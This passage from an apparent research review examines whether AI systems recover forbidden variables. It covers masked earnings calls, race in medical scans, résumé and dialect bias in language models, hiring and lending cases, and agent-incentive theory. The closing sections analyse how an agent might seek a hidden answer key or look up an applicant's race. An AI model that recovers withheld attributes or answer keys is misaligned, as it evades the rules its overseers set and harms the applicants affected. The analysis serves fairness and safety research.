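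Later studies asked models to name the company. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked the names, numbers, places and dates in earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with analysts. From a passage that mentioned order backlogs, a retail division and design centres, GPT-4o identified the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the quarter and year of the call. In their systematic test, the model did best on the largest technology companies, which it had presumably read the most about.

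Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, used a broader sample of American companies and a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini. They compared replacing names, numbers and similar details with placeholders to having a language model mask the text and, if necessary, paraphrase it. The second method hid companies much better, but its low re-identification rate partly follows from the procedure, which kept revising a text for up to three rounds until a language model failed to identify the company. A stronger model might still identify it.

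*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026) set an easier task. Models read 400 masked summaries of company news and chose among four companies from the same sector with similar amounts of news coverage. Models failed most strikingly to identify companies in *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a benchmark for trading agents. Ten leading models were given the masked material that the agents would see and had five guesses at the stock. Even the best did little better than chance.

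| Study | Masked material | Companies identified | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopez-Lira and colleagues | Earnings calls of seven large technology companies | Over 85% for each company; 100% for Apple, Meta and Microsoft | Near 0% |
| Wu and colleagues | Earnings calls with placeholders | 66.9% | Near 0% |
| Wu and colleagues | Earnings calls masked and paraphrased by a language model | 9.0% | Near 0% |
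| Dehkordi and colleagues | News summaries, four candidates | 62–74% for commercial models; 32% for an open-weight model | 28% |
| *From Knowing to Doing* | Input to a trading benchmark, five guesses | 10.2% for the best model | Slightly lower |

So masked text has no general re-identification rate, because the rate depends on how well known the company is, how much distinctive detail survives and which model does the guessing. Removing more detail also makes the text less useful. Wu and colleagues asked a model to judge from each call how likely the company was to have its credit rating downgraded. They used calls from after the model's training data ended, so it could not have remembered the outcomes. Both kinds of masking made its judgments less accurate. One reason is that knowing the company helps a reader interpret the news. For example, 10,000 layoffs mean something different at a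 failing retailer than at a profitable technology company.

Recognising a company is also different from using what a model remembers about it. In the study by Dehkordi and colleagues, removing the masks did not improve the predictions of the model that was best at recognising companies. The open-weight model barely recognised any, but its predictions showed the same pattern of success and failure. Wu and colleagues likewise found that their model's scores predicted downgrades no better in the period covered by its training data than afterwards. Dehkordi and colleagues caution that none of their checks tests memory directly. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that a model that cannot name the company may still draw on what it remembers about the industry or the economy.

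### Race in medical images

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained standard image-recognition networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans. Radiologists have generally assumed that they cannot do this themselves. The networks reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. They also did well on scans from hospitals outside the training data.

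The obvious proxies do not account for this. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses alone with at most 0.61. Even a model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65.

Gichoya and colleagues also degraded the images to find out where the information was. Chest X-rays reduced to 160 by 160 pixels still gave an AUC above 0.95. Adding noise lowered it to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring to between 0.64 and 0.72. Even images of 4 by 4 pixels beat chance. In *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), a preprint of the same study, networks also performed well on images filtered so heavily that its radiologist authors could not tell they were X-rays. Removing any one-ninth of the image made almost no difference. Trying to delete race from an X-ray would therefore probably destroy the medically useful content first.

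This does not hold for every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) trained networks on ultrasound videos of the heart. The networks predicted age and sex well, but their race predictions were much less accurate and did not transfer well between hospitals. The study concluded that the networks were inferring race from other characteristics that differ between groups. However, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues report in *Bias in vital signs?* (2025) that models can learn a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

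### Encoding and use

The networks that recognised race in X-rays had been trained to do so, but a network trained only to detect disease may pick up the information too. To test this, Banerjee and colleagues trained a network to find disease in chest X-rays and then froze it. They replaced its final layer, which produces the diagnosis, with a new one trained to predict race from the network's internal activations, the numbers it computes before producing a diagnosis. For Black patients, the new layer reached an AUC of 0.86. A small classifier of this kind is called a probe, and when it succeeds, researchers say that the model encodes the variable.

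Networks often encode attributes that their tasks do not require. Song and Shmatikov (2020), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, found that a network trained only to classify faces as male or female also learned to recognise race and identity. It could distinguish races absent from its training data. They argued that this is unavoidable for some tasks, because the features needed for the task also contain the sensitive information.

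Training a network to hide an attribute does not reliably remove it either. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained classifiers on social media posts together with an adversary, a second network trained to predict the author's race, gender or age from the classifier's activations. They trained the classifier to do its task while making the adversary's predictions fail. By the end of training the adversary did no better than chance, but a new probe trained on the same activations still predicted the attribute well above chance. Some later erasure methods offer mathematical guarantees, but only against certain kinds of probe.

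Researchers disagree about whether a model that encodes race also relies on it. Banerjee and colleagues thought it likely that disease detectors incorporate racial cues into their decisions. Glocker and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, replied that a probe cannot establish this, because its new final layer can use any activations that predict race, including ones that the original disease layer ignores. They also resampled the test patients to correct for differences between racial groups in make-up and disease prevalence. This removed some of the difference in error rates between the groups, which others had taken as a sign that models use race.

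Yang and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained many models on six chest X-ray datasets, as well as on images of skin and eyes, and found that models that encoded demographic attributes more strongly tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups. Training methods designed to discourage models from using these attributes as shortcuts narrowed the gaps on patients from the same source as the training data, but the improvement often didn't carry over to new hospitals. There, the models with the weakest encoding tended to be the fairest.

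This is better evidence of use than a probe alone, because Yang and colleagues changed the training and saw the gaps shrink. It is still indirect, since a correlation across models may have another cause and training against shortcuts can change more than a model's reliance on race. The objection by Glocker and colleagues also stands, because it is about what a probe can prove, not whether models ever use race. Together, the two studies suggest that some disease detectors rely on demographic information, but neither lets us infer how much a particular detector does so from how well a probe recovers race from it.

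A more direct test is to remove the encoded information from a trained model and see whether its decisions change. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) did this with language models that assessed anonymised résumés. The researchers added a line saying that the candidate belonged to the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly white one (Georgetown or Emory). They used unrelated synthetic data to find a direction in the model's activations that represented race, then removed it. This significantly reduced the bias that the college names had produced. The colleges also differ in prestige and location, so the bias may have had several causes, but the reduction indicates that the models were using race as well as encoding it.

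## Do systems denied a protected attribute still treat groups differently?

Many systems that receive no protected attribute still produce different results for different groups. The system may be using a proxy for the attribute, but a gap can also arise because the groups differ in something relevant to the decision, or because a later stage of the process adds bias. Interpreting each case below therefore requires knowing whether the designers really withheld the attribute, whether there is evidence that the system used a proxy for it, and what else could have produced the gap.

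### When a model gains from a substitute

Prince and Schwarcz argue in *Proxy Discrimination* that a capable model will approximate a withheld attribute without anyone intending it to. Their argument applies only when the attribute helps predict the outcome and the other available data don't capture more directly why it does. Any combination of features that tracks the attribute then improves the model's predictions, and a model trained for accuracy will usually find one with enough data.

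They define proxy discrimination narrowly. A neutral practice that harms one group counts only if it is useful to the firm at least partly because it correlates with membership in that group. An income threshold would not count if income predicted repayment equally well within every group, even if the threshold excluded more Black applicants than white ones.

Whether better data would solve the problem depends on why the attribute is predictive. If sex predicts car accidents only because men drive more, an insurer that records mileage has no reason to infer sex. But if a genetic variant causes disease, nothing else measures the risk as directly until symptoms appear, so a health insurer's model would still predict disease more accurately by using any sign that a customer carries the variant.

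One test of this argument is whether substitution is stronger where the attribute would add more to the prediction.

### A résumé screener and an advertising tool

In 2014 Amazon's engineers began building a program to rate job applicants from one to five stars, according to five people familiar with the project who spoke to Reuters (Dastin, 2018, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*). The engineers trained the program on résumés Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The program marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers made it neutral towards those terms but could not be sure that it would not mark down others. Amazon disbanded the team by early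 2017, and said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

The word "women's" is hard to dispute as a proxy, since it reveals a lot about an applicant's sex and almost nothing about their ability to program. The case also fits Prince and Schwarcz's condition, because the program learned from Amazon's past recruitment, in which being male was predictive, whether or not it had anything to do with doing the job well. But Amazon published no data, so nobody outside the company knows how large the effect was. Dastin's sources also said that the program often recommended unqualified people, so some of what it learned may have been noise.

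Facebook's case is better documented. Its Lookalike Audiences tool took a list of people from an advertiser and found other users who resembled them. Civil rights groups sued over discriminatory housing advertisements, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to provide a modified version for housing, credit and job advertisements. The new version ignored several profile fields, including age, gender, religious and political views, school and zip code. *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) compared the two versions.

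They drew lists of 10,000 people from public voter records, which include each voter's sex and age and, in North Carolina, race. They gave each list to both versions of the tool. To compare sex and age, they ran the same advertisement to the two resulting audiences and used Facebook's delivery statistics. Facebook does not report race, so they estimated what share of a large list of Black voters each audience contained, and did the same with a similar list of white voters.

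| List given to the tool | Original version | Version without the protected fields |
|---|---|---|
| All women | 96.1% of delivery to women | 91.2% of delivery to women |
| All men | Over 99% of delivery to men | Over 95% of delivery to men |
| Black voters | Contained 61.0% of the Black list and 16.0% of the white list | Contained 62.3% of the Black list and 12.3% of the white list |
| White voters | Contained 16.9% of the Black list and 42.0% of the white list | Contained 10.4% of the Black list and 35.8% of the white list |

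The race figures cover only people who appear in the voter lists, a small part of each audience, so Sapiezynski and colleagues call them suggestive. The results for sex are much firmer, but they are also to be expected given the experiment's design. The tool's task was to find people like those on the list, and the main thing the people on an all-women list had in common was their sex, so the task amounted to little more than inferring sex. Few real employers would supply such a list.

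In a more realistic test, the researchers gave the modified tool a list of Facebook employees, as if the company wanted to recruit similar people. Men received 88% of the resulting job advertisements, compared with 54% when the list consisted of random Americans. This result is harder to interpret because the tool could still consider profession and field of study. It may have found other technology workers, who are mostly men, without selecting for sex itself.

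Facebook's delivery system added further skew after the tool had chosen the audience. When the researchers advertised supermarket jobs and artificial intelligence jobs to the same roughly balanced audience, the supermarket advertisement went mostly to women (72%) and the artificial intelligence advertisement went mostly to men (66%). In 2022, Facebook's parent company, Meta, agreed to retire the modified tool under a settlement with the US Justice Department.

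### Mortgages and the limits of the proxy explanation

*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared predictions of default on US mortgages from logistic regression, the traditional method, and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. If lenders switched to the random forest, Black and Hispanic borrowers would be less likely than others to see their predicted risk fall.

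They considered two explanations. One is *triangulation*, their term for reconstructing an excluded characteristic such as race from the permitted features. The other is *flexibility*, the newer method's ability to capture complicated relationships between the permitted features and default.

A more flexible model can widen the gap between racial groups even when race adds nothing to its predictions. Suppose an old model uses only income and predicts a 10% default rate for everyone with a moderate income. A newer model also uses debt. Among moderate earners, 16% of those with heavy debts default, compared with 4% of those with light debts, and the new model predicts these rates. The rates are the same in both racial groups, but 60% of moderate earners in one group have heavy debts and only 40% in the other. The average prediction is therefore 11.2% for the more indebted group and 8.8% for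 the other. The new model creates a gap of 2.4 percentage points, although knowing an applicant's race would not change its prediction for anyone.

To separate the two explanations, Fuster and colleagues fitted each method with and without race. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Start with logistic regression without race, and measure its accuracy.
2. Add race to it. A new method that did nothing except reconstruct race could at best match this model, so the gain at this step is the most that triangulation alone could deliver.
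3. Replace logistic regression with the random forest, keeping race in both. Neither model now has any need to guess race, so the gain at this step comes from flexibility.

Triangulation accounted for 8% or less of the total improvement in accuracy, and flexibility for the rest. Fuster and colleagues also put the predictions into a simple model of a competitive mortgage market. In their summary for VoxEU, an economics policy site, they report that machine learning would help disadvantaged groups get mortgages but would widen the differences in the interest rates they pay, again mainly because of flexibility.

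Most of the wider gap in interest rates would have appeared even if the algorithm could not infer who was Black. This seriously limits the proxy explanation, because the gap alone does not show that the algorithm inferred race.

The result doesn't contradict Prince and Schwarcz, because their condition was barely met. Race added little to the prediction of default once a model had the usual underwriting data, so reconstructing it would have helped little. For the same reason, an agent that could look up every borrower's race would not predict default much better in this setting. That might change with other data or another outcome. The study also had default data only for loans that lenders had granted, and race might add more among rejected applicants.

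Differences that result from a model's flexibility can also be unfair. If one group has more debt because lenders used to charge it more, a model that measures debt accurately will pass on the effects of those higher charges. A rule against using race does not prohibit this, but a rule about outcomes might.

### Four million job applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of hiring software in real use, draws on records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the applicants had played online games that the company pymetrics designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game play of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database.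 The model then recommended applicants who played like the employees.

The games contain no overt demographic information, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it. With all positions pooled, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. This passes the usual American test, the four-fifths rule, which flags a practice when a group's selection rate is below 80% of the most-selected group's rate and the difference is statistically significant.

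Pooling the positions hid larger differences. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately and corrected for the number of tests, 10.6% of positions failed for Black applicants, 5.3% for Asian applicants and 0.5% for white applicants. About a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to positions that failed for them. If the models for those positions had recommended Black applicants at the rate of the most-selected group, another 11,513 applications would have gone forward.

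The study found a difference in outcomes but did not establish its cause or test whether any features of the games act as proxies for race. A client's current employees may have been mostly white, and the model may have learned something about their play that was related to race but not to the job, much as Facebook's tool reproduced the make-up of the list it received. Applicants may also have differed in traits that matter for the work. Bommasani and colleagues could not distinguish these possibilities because they had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted performance. Only about 40% of applicants reported their race, and the researchers expect this led them to undercount the failing positions.

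The researchers' summary for Stanford HAI, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, goes further, saying that such tools "increase racial bias". The data do not show an increase, because there are no records of how the same employers would have chosen without the software. The data also stop at the software's recommendation. For this reason, *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, follows candidates through several stages of recruitment.

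### Dialect as a signal of race

Prince and Schwarcz discuss models trained to predict the outcome that a firm cares about. A general-purpose language model asked to screen applicants has usually had no such training, so it has not been trained to infer race to make its predictions more accurate. It may still treat groups differently because of associations it learned from text.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They gave models short texts in African American English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans, and in standard American English. Some pairs of texts had the same meaning in both dialects. Without mentioning race, they asked the models to judge the person who had written or spoken each text.

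The models, which included GPT-4, matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical criminal trial where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, they convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. In a hypothetical murder case, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second. The same models gave much more favourable answers when asked explicitly about Black people. Training with human feedback had made their explicit statements about race more positive without removing the effect of dialect.

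Because the researchers changed the dialect and kept the meaning the same, dialect must have caused the difference within those pairs. It is less clear that the models inferred race, since they might be biased against any non-standard English. Hofmann and colleagues tested this with Appalachian English, Indian English and text with artificial errors, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard language could not fully explain the results. However, the models had almost no information besides dialect, while a real application contains qualifications that might outweigh it. The models in the study are also now several generations old.

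### Bias that returns with realistic detail

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, by Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, used real résumés. In most of their tests, they gave each résumé a name and pronouns that signalled a Black or white man or woman, and told the model not to let race or sex influence its decision. This tests the "not used" reading of an exclusion rule, since the attributes were not strictly withheld. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates for the same résumés under different names.

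Earlier studies had found that such instructions worked. Karvonen and Marks found the same in a simple test, where the gap was close to zero with a bare résumé and any of four anti-bias instructions. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's description added, the gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open-weight model, rose from 2 percentage points to 11. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

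Small changes to the prompt had effects that were hard to predict. Asking the commercial models to reason briefly before answering eliminated the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. An employer that tested its prompt once and found no bias could later introduce bias by adding a sentence about how competitive the job was.

Every gap favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, the opposite of what Amazon's program did and of what Hofmann and colleagues found with dialect. Removing Meta's language about diversity left the gaps about the same size, so that language does not seem to explain them. Developers' efforts to prevent discrimination against Black people and women may have overcorrected, particularly where the signal is a recognisable name, but the experiments do not test that. Whatever the cause, one cannot predict the direction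 of a language model's bias from the history of discrimination against a group.

The models' stated reasons did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. In one pair of résumés that were identical except for the name, the model accepted Tamika Williams because her government experience was transferable and rejected Todd Baker partly because his experience was mainly in government.

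Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks altered the models' internal activations instead. They ran a model on unrelated, synthetic texts about people of different races and averaged its activations for each group. The difference between the two averages, rescaled to account for how much each activation normally varies, gives a direction u that represents race. They set the length of u to 1. For any new text with activations v, the quantity v·u measures how far the activations lie along that direction. The method replaces this value with b, the midpoint between the two groups:

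v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Afterwards, every candidate has the same neutral value along the race direction. The researchers did the same for gender, and applied both edits at every layer and every position in the text. This is a simple form of concept erasure, which means altering a model's activations so that a chosen variable can no longer be read from them.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1, including in the test that used anonymised résumés and college alumni networks. That test is the study's best evidence of proxy use because the others signalled race through names.

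The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points, depending on the model. More worryingly for an employer, it changed how strict some models were. Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate in the realistic setting rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. The paper attributes such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but closing a 12-point gap by raising one of two equally sized groups would raise the overall rate by only 6 points, so the edit must have affected other judgements too. It also requires access to a model's internals, which an employer that rents a commercial model does not have.

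Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026) found similar trouble with instructions in job and news recommendations. In *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, they gave three small open-weight models a user's recent history and asked for five suggestions. They then replaced the neutral "this user" with "him", "her" or "them", or with a role such as "a senior citizen", and measured how much the suggestions changed. By this measure, a model is unfair if its suggestions change much more for some groups than for others.

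At best, an instruction to avoid bias reduced the unevenness between age groups in job recommendations by 74%. The same kinds of instruction often made gender differences larger. In Gemma 2's job recommendations, the gap between the most and least affected pronouns rose from 0.061 without an instruction to between 0.167 and 0.180 with one. The models sometimes overcorrected, for instance by recommending mainly news about women to a user described as "her". The age results are harder to judge because being a college student is relevant to which jobs suit someone. Pronouns are less relevant to job fit, so the gender results are better evidence of whether instructions work.

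### The case against Workday

American courts are considering whether a supplier of hiring software is liable for gaps of this kind. Many large employers use Workday's software to receive and screen applications, and its customers include scores of US banks (Crosman, 2026, *The risks of the Workday AI lawsuit for banks*). Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, alleging that its algorithms discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, 2026, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*). He alleges that the software kept him out of more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*).

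Mobley's complaint relies on proxies. He says that his applications showed his degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and that some employers required tests that could reveal a mental health condition. Morehouse is also one of the colleges that Karvonen and Marks used to signal race, but they did not test Workday's software. Workday denies discriminating. It has said that its tools compare an applicant's qualifications with those the employer asks for, and that it does not train them to use or even identify protected characteristics.

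In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in Northern California allowed Mobley's disparate-impact claims to proceed, on the theory that Workday acts as an agent of the employers that use it. She dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination. She noted that one rejection had arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which made it plausible that software had made the decision. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim.

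The case survived another challenge in June 2026, when a federal judge refused to dismiss claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The claims include disability discrimination and violations of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply, a position the judge called "odd" for a company based in the state (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*).

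None of these rulings establishes that the software discriminates. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation of the law. Mobley can win the disparate-impact claims by proving an unjustified difference in outcomes, so even a verdict for him on those claims would not settle whether the software used a proxy. To show that it did, his experts would need access to the models, for example to submit the same application with and without the Morehouse degree.

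## When does a goal give an agent reason to recover a forbidden variable?

Recovering a forbidden variable takes effort, and an agent has reason to make that effort only if the result would help it achieve its goal. Decision theorists measure this with the value of information, which Ronald Howard defined in 1966 as the gain in expected utility from observing something before acting. Utility is a number for how well an outcome serves the goal. Expected utility is its average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For an observation X and a decision d,

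VoI(X) = E[max_d E(U | d, X)] − max_d E(U | d)

The first term is how well an agent can expect to do if it sees X and then makes the best decision. The second is how well it can expect to do if it decides without seeing X. Free information never has a negative value, because the agent could ignore it. It has no value if the agent would make the same decision whatever it saw.

### What a flag is worth

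In the lending example, two groups of equal size default at rates of 10% and 20%. If the bank earns 10 on a repaid loan and loses 80 on a default, lending to an applicant with default probability p earns 10(1 − p) − 80p = 10 − 90p on average, so the bank should lend only if p is below 11.1%.

With no information about applicants, the agent predicts 15% for everyone and declines them all. With one neighbourhood flag, it predicts 12% or 18%. Both are above the 11.1% cutoff, so it still declines everyone and the flag adds no profit. With two flags, it predicts 10.6% for the 34% of applicants who have both flags off. Lending to them earns 0.47 each, or 0.16 per applicant overall. If the agent knew everyone's group, it would lend to the whole first group at a profit of 1 each, or 0.5 per applicant overall.

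The table adds two other kinds of information. Income stability comes from the version of the example in which 30% of people with unstable incomes and 5% of people with stable incomes default.

| What the agent learns | Whom it approves | Value per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| One flag | Nobody | 0 |
| Two flags | The 34% with both flags off | 0.16 |
| Group membership | The first group (50%) | 0.50 |
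| Income stability | People with stable incomes (60%) | 3.30 |
| Who will default | Everyone who will repay (85%) | 8.50 |

In the last row, the forbidden variable is the outcome itself, such as a hidden answer key or a future share price. With these numbers, knowing the outcome is worth 17 times as much as knowing group membership, so an agent has a much stronger reason to look for an answer key than for an applicant's race.

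The first flag changes nothing by itself, so an agent that judged each search by its immediate benefit would never look it up. An agent that plans ahead would look it up and stop if it was on, because the risk would be 15% even if the second flag was off. If the first flag was off, the agent would look up the second. This takes an average of 1.5 searches per applicant and earns 0.16 before search costs, so the agent profits if each search costs less than about 0.107.

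Economists have known about this pattern since 1984, when Radner and Stiglitz gave conditions under which the first small amount of information has no marginal value. Chade and Schlee (2000) point out in *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* that useful information must then bring increasing returns over some range. The pattern is not universal. According to Whitmeyer (2024) in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, whether returns diminish depends on how one measures the quantity of information. It also depends on the payoffs: if a default cost the bank 70 instead of 80, the bank could lend at any risk below 12.5%, and the first flag would be worth 0.2 per applicant.

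The agent's incentive also depends on how the bank scores it. An agent scored on the accuracy of its predictions immediately improves its score by using the first flag, because predictions of 12% and 18% are closer to the truth on average than 15%. A bank that rewards accuracy can therefore give its agent a reason to collect proxies that would not change any loan decisions.

### Finding incentives in a diagram

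These calculations require numbers that designers rarely have. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how to identify possible incentives from a causal influence diagram, which requires only a list of what affects what. The diagram's nodes represent variables in the world, the agent's decision and the agent's utility. Arrows represent causal effects, and an arrow into the decision means the agent observes that variable before deciding.

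In one of their examples, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and education affects their grade. Gender has no effect on grades in this invented group of students. The model's utility is its accuracy.

We can check whether race could have value of information by drawing an arrow from race to the prediction, as if the model could observe race, and seeing whether race is still connected to accuracy given the model's other observations. A known variable blocks a path if it is in the middle of a causal chain or is a common cause. A variable that two others jointly affect blocks a path only while it is unknown. In the coin example, knowing whether exactly one coin landed heads makes each coin informative about the other. If every path is blocked,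 race has no value of information, whatever the probabilities in the model. Here, the high school blocks the path from race to grades, so a model that observes the school gains nothing from also observing race.

But race still influences the prediction through the school. Everitt and colleagues call this a response incentive, meaning that every optimal policy would change some decisions if the variable changed. To check for one, they delete the arrows from observations that don't help with the decision, such as gender, and look for a remaining chain of arrows from the variable to the decision. In this example, a chain still runs from race to school to prediction.

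This is closely related to counterfactual fairness, a standard under which a decision is fair if it would have been the same had the person's race been different. Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies violate this standard exactly when there is a response incentive on race. They suggest removing the high school from the model's inputs, which has the following effect:

| The model's inputs | Could it gain from learning race? | Can there be an incentive to respond to race? |
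|---|---|---|
| Gender and high school | No | Yes |
| Gender only | Yes | No |

The redesign works for a model with fixed inputs, since the model has no way to learn race. But when an agent has a search engine, removing a proxy can give it a reason to recover the variable behind the proxy. Before the change, the agent's predictions depended on race, but it had no reason to look race up. Now that they don't, it could improve them by finding out either the race or the school.

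A diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists. For example, the neighbourhood flag passes the test for value of information because it is connected to default through group membership, but it is worth nothing when the loss on a default is 80. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot compare the strength of incentives and that designers must know the causal relationships to use it. Their theorems cover only a single decision, while an agent decides again after each tool call. Designers can treat the agent's whole search strategy as one decision, but the diagram must then include everything its tools could return.

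### When withholding a variable introduces unfairness

Accurate training data do not remove the incentive either. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) describes a music course with a final test that men and women pass at the same rate. A model predicts the final result from an earlier test that is biased against women. Half of each sex has high musical aptitude. All the high-aptitude men pass the earlier test, but only 90% of the high-aptitude women do. Among low-aptitude people of either sex, 5% pass it. In the final test, 95% of high-aptitude people and 5% of low-aptitude people pass.

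The best prediction from the earlier test alone gives students who passed it a 90.5% chance of passing the final and those who failed it about a 10% chance. Women fail the earlier test more often, so their average predicted chance is four percentage points lower than men's, although they do no worse on the final. Ashurst and colleagues call this introduced unfairness, because the training data contain no such gap.

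Sex has value of information here because a man who fails the test must have low aptitude, while a woman who fails may have high aptitude. If the designers give the model sex as an input, the prediction for women who failed rises to 14% and the gap disappears. Ashurst and colleagues prove that supplying the attribute always removes the incentive to introduce a gap in average outcomes if the model's best strategy is to predict the expected outcome. However, a model given sex as an input uses it in every prediction, which a rule against use forbids. Adding sex also lowers the prediction for women who passed, from 90.5% to 90.3%.

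The proviso excludes yes-or-no predictions. In another of their examples, 51% of mathematics graduates and 49% of statistics graduates pass a hiring test, and 80% of men but only 20% of women studied mathematics. A model that predicts these percentages reproduces the true gap of 1.2 points between men and women. A model that must predict "pass" or "fail" predicts a pass for every mathematics graduate and a fail for every statistics graduate, which widens the gap to 60 points. Inferring sex would not improve its predictions, because sex adds no information about the result once the degree is known. A large gap can therefore appear even where the agent would gain nothing from the forbidden variable.

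It is less clear how often this happens outside constructed examples. Ashurst and colleagues generated 1,000 random models that met their conditions for introduced unfairness even when the model predicts the expected outcome. Only 16% had an introduced gap of more than one percentage point.

### What capable agents must know about the world

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that makes good decisions under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The model covers everything that causally affects the agent's utility, including variables the agent never observes.

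Their proof finds the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a lender knows nothing about individual applicants except the share who have unstable incomes. If 30% of applicants with unstable incomes default and 5% of the others do, the lender should stop lending once that share exceeds 24%. If it stops at the right point, we can infer something about the default rates from that point. Repeating this with many kinds of change recovers the causal structure and all its probabilities, or an approximation of them if the agent is only nearly optimal.

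Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, dropped the changes to the environment and varied the agent's goals instead. They consider agents that pursue goals made up of up to n steps and whose chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. To find out what such an agent has learned about a probability P, they offer it a bet. It must repeat an action many times, and commit at the start to getting a certain result either at most k times or more than k times. Its choice reveals which it treats as more likely, and varying k narrows down P. The error in the estimate is at most

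√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an optimal agent and an outcome with a probability of one half, this error bound is 0.1 at 51 steps and 0.01 at 5,001. Agents that can plan further ahead must therefore have learned more accurate models. The result does not hold for agents whose goals concern only the immediate outcome of one action. Richens and colleagues construct such an agent that is optimal whatever the probabilities are, so the probabilities cannot be recovered from its behaviour.

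Even an agent with a single goal encodes some information about its environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) calculates that an optimal policy contains n log m bits, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions available in each. With two actions, that is one bit per state, enough to record which action is better. A lender that only approves or declines needs to know whether each kind of applicant is above or below 11.1%, and may need little else.

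The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent observes the full state of its environment, so it does not apply when a variable is hidden. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed this assumption, but only for goals defined in terms of the true state of the world. An agent whose goals concern only what it can observe may be optimal without knowing the underlying state. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved a result that fits exclusion rules better. If two histories call for opposite decisions, an agent that treats them alike must do badly on at least one, so an agent that performs well must distinguish them in memory. It need not distinguish histories when no task requires it to.

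In the lending example, Nayebi's result means that a profitable agent must distinguish applicants with both flags off from everyone else, but not that the agent stores a guess about their group. If group makes no difference to the right decision, or if the agent has seen nothing related to group, the theorem requires nothing of the agent.

These theorems concern general relationships, such as how incomes differ between groups and how income affects default. An agent could know all of these without knowing a particular applicant's race, so the theorems don't imply that it will find out. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that a world model cannot support a better decision than its inputs allow, because it computes its predictions from those inputs. A better decision requires new evidence, such as a search result.

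General knowledge makes a forbidden variable easier to recover once an agent has the relevant evidence, as when BISG estimates a person's race from their surname and address. So the theorems are a good reason to expect that capable agents can infer forbidden variables, but not that they will try. The case is different when the forbidden variable is a fact the model may remember from its training data, such as a company's past results.

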